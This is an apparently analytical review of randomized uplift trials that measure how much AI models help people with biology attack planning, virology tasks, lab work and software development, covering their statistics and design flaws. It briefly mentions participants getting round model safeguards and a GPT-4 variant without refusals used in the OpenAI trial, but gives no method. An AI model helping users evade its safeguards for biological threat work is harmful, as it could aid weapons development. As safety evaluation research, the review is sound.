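| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding tasks that represent the real activity | Construct | Slightly | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing a suitable control | Construct | Partly | Common conventions for controls |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Slightly | Phased product rollouts as natural experiments |
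| Uneven and changing skill with AI | Internal, external | Partly | Training, or measuring skill first |
| A model that changes mid-study | Construct, internal | Strongly | Fixed model versions |
| Contamination and shared tips | Internal | Partly | Blocking, monitoring and separating the arms |
| Participants' expectations | Internal, external | Partly | Further analysis after the study |
| Missing details in published reports | External | Slightly | Tiered access to sensitive details |
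| Applying results to later models and users | External | Slightly | Clearer reference points for comparison |

The remaining solution is to use AI tools in the research, for example by having AI agents try the tasks before people do. This could reveal a broken task cheaply, though agents may not behave as people do.

A publicly available model may change during a study. One interviewee noticed that such a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If every participant gets the update on the same day, the comparison between the arms can still be fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing service. This weakens construct validity if the researchers meant to test one model. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, internal validity suffers as well, because people in the same arm have received different treatments.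 A developer testing its own unreleased model can usually avoid this by keeping a copy unchanged.

**Contamination.** Control participants can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas controls in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, but a fifth of the controls secretly use AI and benefit fully. The control arm's success rate rises to 8%, so the measured difference shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the ratio from 4 to 2.5. For 80% power, researchers would need 128 people per arm instead of 73. Contamination therefore makes a model look less helpful than it is, which can lead a misuse study to understate the risk. Active Site blocked chatbots on the laptops it provided and on its network. In an exit survey, 4 of 76 controls still reported occasional help from AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. More may have used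 it without saying so. Some practitioners recommend an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from one today and a lot after six months of practice. If one arm of a study happens to get more of the experienced users, the comparison is distorted. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring skill first, then assigning people at random within each skill group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this, but warns that testing whether uplift differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for uplift overall. It is harder to ensure that the results apply outside the trial, because a trial measures how well today's participants use the model, while a developer may want to know what users will manage two years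 after release.

Participants can tell whether they have a chatbot, because there is no placebo version of one. Those who expect AI to help may try harder, and controls who feel left out may give up sooner. The guidelines advise giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for controls, so that a nicer interface doesn't add to the difference between groups. Controls will still notice that the chatbot is missing. Whether the effect of participants' expectations counts as an error depends on the research question. People who choose to use a chatbot probably expect it to help, so optimism may be part of the effect in real life too. But researchers can't then attribute all of the difference to the model's ability, and the result may not carry over to people who trust AI less.

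### Two proposals for better studies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* both recommend pre-registration, larger samples and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, but they differ on whether false alarms or missed effects are worse. The first paper covers studies of any AI effect, good or bad, and focuses mainly on preventing false alarms. For new claims that AI caused something, it lowers the usual 5% significance threshold to 0.5%, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* covers only harmful uses. It argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so it keeps the 5% threshold and asks for 95% power.

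Both approaches increase the sample by similar amounts. The figures below come from the formula above and assume 80% power for the guidelines, which don't name a level:

| Standard | People per arm, 5% to 20% | People per arm, 5% to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% threshold, 80% power | 73 | 432 |
| 0.5% threshold, 80% power (the guidelines) | 123 | about 730 |
| 5% threshold, 95% power (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*) | 120 | 715 |
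| 0.5% threshold, 95% power | 183 | about 1,090 |

The smallest effect researchers choose to look for affects the required sample size more than either standard does. With a control rate of 5%, a study needs only 77 people per arm to have 95% power to detect the suggested ratio of 5, but it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. A developer that considers a doubling unacceptable would need more than 700 people per arm, or a different outcome measure that captures partial progress.

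The argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* seems more persuasive for dangerous tasks. With a strict threshold for evidence of harm, more studies of dangerous models will find no significant result, which people often misread as reassurance. A stricter threshold makes more sense for a claim that a chatbot helps patients make better decisions, because a false positive could persuade people to rely on something that doesn't work.

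The two papers also differ on openness. The guidelines call for researchers to publish their full plan, anonymised data and computer code, while *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes putting sensitive material in controlled-access repositories. Neither proposal has been used much yet. The guidelines state that nobody has tested whether following them improves research, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses assumed values in its worked example of the similarity score.

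## What have uplift trials found for work at a computer?

Trials of computer-based work have found effects ranging from a roughly fourfold improvement to a slowdown. In 2023, people planning an imaginary biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. Two years later, novices with newer models did far better than controls on hard biology questions, while experienced programmers took longer to do their own work when they could use AI. The results differ partly because of the models and partly because of the tasks and people that researchers chose.

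### Two trials of attack planning from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three played malicious groups. Each team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write an attack plan. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023.

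Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, so a plan that was strong in only one of the two scored lower than it would have with an ordinary average. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

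Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those written without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet usefully assist with planning such an attack. But with only 12 teams, the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so a moderate benefit is still possible. It is somewhat more reassuring that no team in either group produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

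Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15 teams, although both had a model. A third extra team, skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, had the best score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. But only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario. With so few teams, quirks like these can easily hide the effect of a model.

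Refusals weakened the trial further. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google, so the trial largely compared internet users with other internet users who had first tried a chatbot. The second model was more willing to answer, but it gave its answers in small portions that needed checking. The results are therefore some evidence about those products with their safeguards on, but much weaker evidence about what the underlying models could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

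OpenAI avoided this problem for half of its participants in a trial it published the same month. The trial, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), included 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, in a supervised room without their phones. The students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks on different stages of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn how to make a particular weapon from start to finish.

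| Participants | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists | Without refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The biologists may have gained more than the students because they knew more or because their model rarely refused, and the trial can't separate these explanations. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and students spent time trying to get round the safeguards. Some of the gain in completeness may also come from the length of GPT-4's answers, whereas people who find a detail online don't always write it down.

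### The dispute over significance

None of the differences in OpenAI's trial was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason.

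The correction makes sense if researchers haven't named a main outcome in advance. But it makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself argued that missing a dangerous effect could be worse than a false alarm. With about 25 people in each arm of each cohort, the trial could detect only very large effects even before the correction. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its main outcome, much of the dispute would have been unnecessary.

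OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" is too strong for a trial of this size. The average gains were mild, but the true gains could have been larger. RAND's conclusion, quoted by Walsh, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" is also too strong, because the exercise measured only written plans.

The scoring in OpenAI's trial may also have hidden some of the model's help. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A failed step also stops a real project, but a real attacker can go back and fix the mistake.

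In 2025, RAND published a very different assessment, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They cited examples that in their view showed models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Such examples can't measure how much better people do with a model than without one, so they don't overturn the 2024 result. But that result covered models from summer 2023 and gave little reason for confidence in later ones.

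### Novices and hard biology questions

Anthropic had reported uplift trials of single models in its system cards. Zhang and colleagues studied what novices could do with several models at once, since a real attacker could compare answers from competing companies. Their participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and various Claude models, among others. The control group could use the internet, with AI summaries hidden from the search results.

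The study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from six of the sets over two months. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did a single longer task from the other two sets, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

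Overall, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The reported ratio of 4.16, which is probably an odds ratio, has a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The gain varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Average score, internet only | Average score, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
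| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

AI helped on all of the eight task sets except the long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so participants had to interpret a known method instead of finding one. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If so, much of AI's benefit on such tasks may come from finding the right source, and a user who already has it may gain little. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this one task isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

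Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On the virology test, novices averaged 27.7% and experts 22.2%. Experts did better on molecular biology, averaging 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison probably favours the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Scale AI tracked the novices' progress every 30 minutes, which suggests that novices often had more than 30 minutes. It would be useful to know how experts do with the same models and time.

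The uplift was clearly larger than in the 2024 trials, but better models are only one possible reason. Participants also had several models to choose from and, unlike the RAND teams, didn't have to write a whole attack plan, in which one serious mistake can ruin the rest. They also didn't have to carry out an experiment. Active Site's trial, which tested laboratory work, found no significant gain on its main outcome.

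Safeguards seem to have hindered participants much less than in the RAND exercise. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers inferred it mostly from what participants wrote, and people may not mention every refusal. The virology test also leaves out openly hazardous material, so its questions are probably less likely to be refused than a request for an attack plan.

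Participants in both arms were overconfident. When they felt completely certain of an answer, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and controls about 35%. A novice who felt certain of an answer reached with the model's help could therefore still be wrong more than half the time, and might not find out until an experiment failed.

### Why models alone often beat the novices using them

On the molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49%, while novices who could use models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices could have pasted in each question and copied the answer, so to score lower they must often have rejected a correct answer, relied on a weaker model, or left out something the model needed.

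The paper has some evidence for the first of these. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking answers is usually wise, but a novice may be unable to tell which of two expert-sounding explanations is right.

The result of an uplift study reflects the participants' skill with AI as well as the model's ability, because it is largely up to them to elicit good work from the model. In a capability test, trained evaluators do this. If the model alone scores much higher than the people using it, uplift could rise after release because people learn to use it better. A developer could check for this by running the model alone on the same tasks, and by adding an arm in which participants are thoroughly trained or are told to trust the model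 unless they have a specific reason not to.

However, the gap doesn't show that the model would do better without people in a real project, where somebody still has to describe the problem and act on the advice.

The one clear exception to the pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 28%, the best model alone 21%, and the average model 11%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks, but the questions in their study were multiple choice. Some were also available online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early after a few participants found them. The novices may also have done better because they could search the web and consult several models, while each model alone had to answer in a single attempt. These explanations seem at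 least as likely as a special benefit of conversation.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

Software suits uplift studies because the tasks are harmless and researchers can recruit people who do the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers, who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each.

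The developers described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive just because AI wrote longer code or split the work into smaller pieces, as they could in earlier studies that counted lines of code or completed changes.

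Becker and colleagues measured the relative change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they used AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%; METR, 2026). At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take about 46 minutes, and after the study they still believed AI had made them faster, estimating about 48 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted about 37 minutes on average.

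The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, 34%, but the AI condition had by chance received slightly harder tasks. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' predictions from before the coin flip.

The developers could predict quite well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about how AI affected their speed, not about estimating time in general. Evaluators can't rely on people to report whether a model makes them faster, even after weeks of use.

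The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge. The tools were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These explanations are tentative because 16 developers are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

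A different choice of people and tasks can reverse the result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task and found that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues cite a trial in which developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but they note that such a task is unusual in professional work and probably resembles much of the models' training data.

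AI may therefore help most when people don't already know the code they're working on, which would fit the large gains among biology novices. However, the biologists in OpenAI's study gained more than the students, though they also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse.

### The developers who didn't want to go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The design was mostly the same, but the pay was lower, at $50 an hour.

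| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates for the second trial suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable anyway, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people who expected the most from AI. The lower pay also made recruitment harder.

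Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, researchers will measure a saving of 10%, even if they randomize those tasks properly.

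Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest to do by hand, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long either task had taken.

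METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than its first trial found, and that its new estimates likely understate the gain. Its argument about the direction of the bias is convincing, but the size of the gain is much less certain. METR can't determine the size from its conversations with participants, given how wrong developers' estimates were in the first trial. The same doubt applies to METR's May 2026 survey, in which technical employees thought AI had made them roughly twice as valuable to their organisations, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*.

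### What can a study measure when everyone uses AI?

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, very few of the biologists used language models every day, so a control group without AI was still a fairly natural comparison for them. It was less natural for the students, about half of whom already used the models daily.

Even if researchers can persuade regular AI users to work without it, those users may be out of practice and work more slowly than they did before they had AI. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The difference between the arms would then include lost practice as well as the help that AI provides. METR didn't measure this effect, so nobody knows how large it was in its trial.

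The problem is smaller when researchers choose the tasks, because participants can't withhold any. A control group without AI therefore still works reasonably well for many misuse studies, in which novices do unfamiliar tasks under supervision for a few hours or days. METR is considering fixed tasks, as well as shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. But fixed tasks would bring back some of the artificiality that its first trial was designed to avoid.

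METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout the trial. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, since they could be without AI for the whole study. The trial would lose statistical power because it would randomize 57 developers instead of more than 800 tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants affect one another. For example, if colleagues share code or AI-generated answers, it may be better to randomize whole teams.

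The main alternative is to give the control group an older AI model. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI, 80 minutes with last year's model and 70 minutes with the new one. A trial would find that the new model saves 30% of the time if the control group had no AI, and 12.5% if it had last year's model. Both results would be correct, but the second is usually closer to what a release would change, because people would otherwise keep using the older model.

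The choice of control can decide whether a model is judged to have crossed a capability threshold. According to the guidelines, many thresholds don't specify whether the person in the comparison already has AI. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, 15% with the previous model and 18% with the new one. The new model makes success 3.6 times as likely as it is without AI, but only 1.2 times as likely as it is with the previous model. A developer whose threshold is a doubling of the success rate could report either that the new model had crossed it or that it had not.

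Developers could reduce the "boiling frog" problem by using the same older model as a control for several years. A model with publicly available weights would suit this because researchers could keep an unchanged copy even if the company stopped offering it. The control would become less realistic over time, but results from different years would share a reference point if the tasks and participants were similar.

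METR also plans to use records of everyday work and better questionnaires. The records can show how widely people use AI. For example, METR estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the changes that developers save on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But the records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers could ask people about this directly in questionnaires, after testing the questions in a small randomized trial to see whether people's answers match their measured times.

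## What have uplift trials found in a laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, people with access to the leading models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a three-part exercise in making a harmless virus than people with only the internet. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the separate tasks. Some researchers think the models didn't help more because laboratory work takes hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. Others point out that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, which newer models may no longer do.

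### Four successes against five

In Active Site's trial, 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues counted participants as successful on the main outcome only if they grew human cells, assembled DNA correctly and produced the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With two more successes, the AI arm would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The models are therefore unlikely to have raised the success rate from 7% to 20%, but they could have doubled it.

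The researchers had also planned to compare the arms on each task:

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with AI | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
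| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The strongest evidence of a benefit came from the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (one-sided P = 0.059). A test for effects in either direction would roughly double the P-value. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The researchers had planned this comparison too, but it deserves less weight because AI may have influenced who kept attending. The two arms lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12, but the kinds of people lost may have differed between the arms.

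The AI arm did better on two of the three core tasks, but fewer people in it completed all three. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine controls, but only 4 of those 14 had also assembled the DNA, compared with 5 of the 9. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt virus production, so the main outcome, completing all three tasks, amounted to succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, only about 2% of controls would have done both (18% × 12%). The actual rate was three times that, probably because a few able people succeeded at most things they tried. Chance could easily have put one or two more of these people in one arm than in the other.

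### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

So few people succeeded that the researchers added an unplanned analysis, fitting one statistical model to all five tasks. The model allowed for differences in participants' skill and assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related, so evidence from each task informed the estimates for the others. The researchers estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

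On a task that 10% of people can do without AI, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 would mean that between 7% and 26% could do it with AI. This makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, no effect or some harm. The average may also hide differences between tasks. If AI is good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at planning DNA assembly, a ratio for a "typical" task may not describe its effect on either one well.

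An exploratory analysis found stronger signs that AI helped. The researchers divided the four tasks other than pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI arm than in the control arm. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Partial progress matters because a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, and someone who has got further may be more likely to finish eventually.

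However, the count of 21 out of 22 is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. In three of the tasks, people passed the first two steps by saying they had started and by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. A chatbot that quickly gave people a wrong plan would improve their scores on these steps.

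The trial also shows how hard it is to choose a good measure of partial progress. In virus production, the milestone was meant to be easier than the full task, but 10 people in the AI arm reached the milestone while 14 met the standard for success. That standard used a different measurement, and the researchers had lowered it after the trial.

### Forecasts of the result

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 77 people what share of each arm would complete the three core tasks. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

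| Source | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's own planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 15-point gap between the overall medians lies well outside the trial's confidence interval, as does the 22-point rise Active Site had assumed. So although the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, it gave good reason to doubt the large one many people had expected.

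Virologists made the least accurate predictions, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that experts had disagreed strongly about how much novices could do without AI. The control arm provided a figure for this, which researchers can use as a baseline in later trials.

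Forecasters didn't change their views of the danger much. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Most seem to have regarded novices' laboratory skill as only one of several factors in the risk. Even if a later trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%.

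The forecasters also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants in an AI arm would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Hands-on skill, poor prompting or wrong advice?

**Hands-on skill.** "Tacit knowledge" is scientists' term for know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep samples sterile or notice that cells look unhealthy. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, virologist Michael Imperiale says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix it next time. Some evidence from the trial supports this view. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead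 of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

But the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed that AI would add 5 percentage points to the success rate for growing cells and 27 points for assembling DNA. Compared with controls, AI users had a success rate 14 points higher for growing cells and 3 points lower for assembling DNA. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the controls learned it without a teacher. Assembling DNA starts with reasoning at a computer, where a language model should be most useful. If a lack of hands-on skill had been the main obstacle, AI should have helped more with the DNA than with the cells.

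**Poor prompting.** Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Righetti thinks many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. If so, the trial understates how much the models could help a practised user.

The trial provides little evidence for or against this. Neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, and prior experience with AI made no clear difference to how much people gained. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit of asking. The researchers also ran these comparisons only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

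The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI requested their first materials for DNA assembly sooner than the control group, but they didn't get to the right materials any faster. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". When an experiment based on such an answer fails, a novice has to work out whether the mistake was in the plan or the pipetting.

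Participants who used AI seem to have become disillusioned with it. Between the second and eighth weeks, their belief that the models were helping them fell, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI users weren't just more worn out by the work.

### What the notebooks revealed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The paper focuses on the part of DNA assembly that participants could do at a computer. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a method for joining them.

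According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly. People apparently had a good plan but couldn't carry it out, which looked like strong evidence that hands-on work was the obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. The researchers checked the notebooks for each person's last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

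| AI users who requested DNA materials | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who could have succeeded at the bench | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The reanalysis weakens the case that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in this task, but doesn't rule it out. Even among people with a workable plan, 59% failed. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those people may even have been more likely to fail there, if the people who spotted bad advice were also more careful in their lab work.

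The recount shows how much a conclusion can depend on how a single step is coded. The original analysis recorded what people had asked for, which turned out to be a poor guide to what they did with it. The recount alone can't show that AI left people worse off than searching the web, because people in the control group could also choose the wrong DNA.

### Putting old problems to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models on problems from the trial. They report that the 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handled badly written prompts much better. They think future trials may therefore find more uplift.

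This kind of replay is much cheaper than a new trial, and its prompts come from real novices, with their omissions and misunderstandings. It can show convincingly that the new model no longer makes a particular error. It is weaker evidence about what a novice would achieve with the new model, because a better first answer would have led the participant to ask a different next question, which nobody can now know. The participant might also have ignored the advice, or followed it and got stuck at the next step.

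If researchers replay only prompts that the old models got wrong, newer models can't look worse, even if they fail on prompts that the old models handled well. A fair comparison needs both kinds of prompts.

A rough calculation can estimate the effect of better advice. If all 31 people with an unworkable plan had received a workable one, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of controls. In the trial, a third of those who assembled the DNA also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about eight people (10%) would have completed all three. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the people with an unworkable plan were as good at the bench as those with a workable one. But it also leaves out any extra help that newer models could give with the other tasks.

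That 10% is somewhat higher than the 7% that forecasters expected for 2026, before they could have known about the reanalysis. A repeat of the trial could still easily miss the improvement. By the earlier sample-size formula, researchers would need more than 1,000 people per arm to detect a rise from 6.6% to 10% on the main outcome with 80% power, but about 150 per arm to detect the rise from 18% to 32% in DNA assembly. It would make sense for a repeat with newer models to register success at DNA assembly as a main outcome.

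### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is useful mainly for its lessons about measurement. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The volunteers had up to two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

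| Result | Internet only (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

These results are compatible with uplift, but the study was far too small to establish it. If AI made no difference and 70% of people could finish, an AI arm of five people would still do better than the control arm more than a third of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who were stuck, so the figures don't show what people could do without that help.

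The last row of the table shows why studies need an objective outcome. One person in each arm finished all the steps but produced no detectable protein. An observer with a checklist would have counted both as successes.

Watching people work also revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the sound and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but some volunteers said that reading its long answers slowed their work.

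Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a laboratory task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site did this in part, by giving everyone the DNA for virus production whether or not they had managed to assemble their own. But people who couldn't grow cells never got to try virus production. The researchers would have learned more about whether AI helps with that task if they had given those people healthy cells.

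The Los Alamos researchers also want a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, leaving room for AI to make a difference. Active Site's core sequence met this condition, but the trial's low statistical power shows that a very hard task also needs good measures of the intermediate steps.

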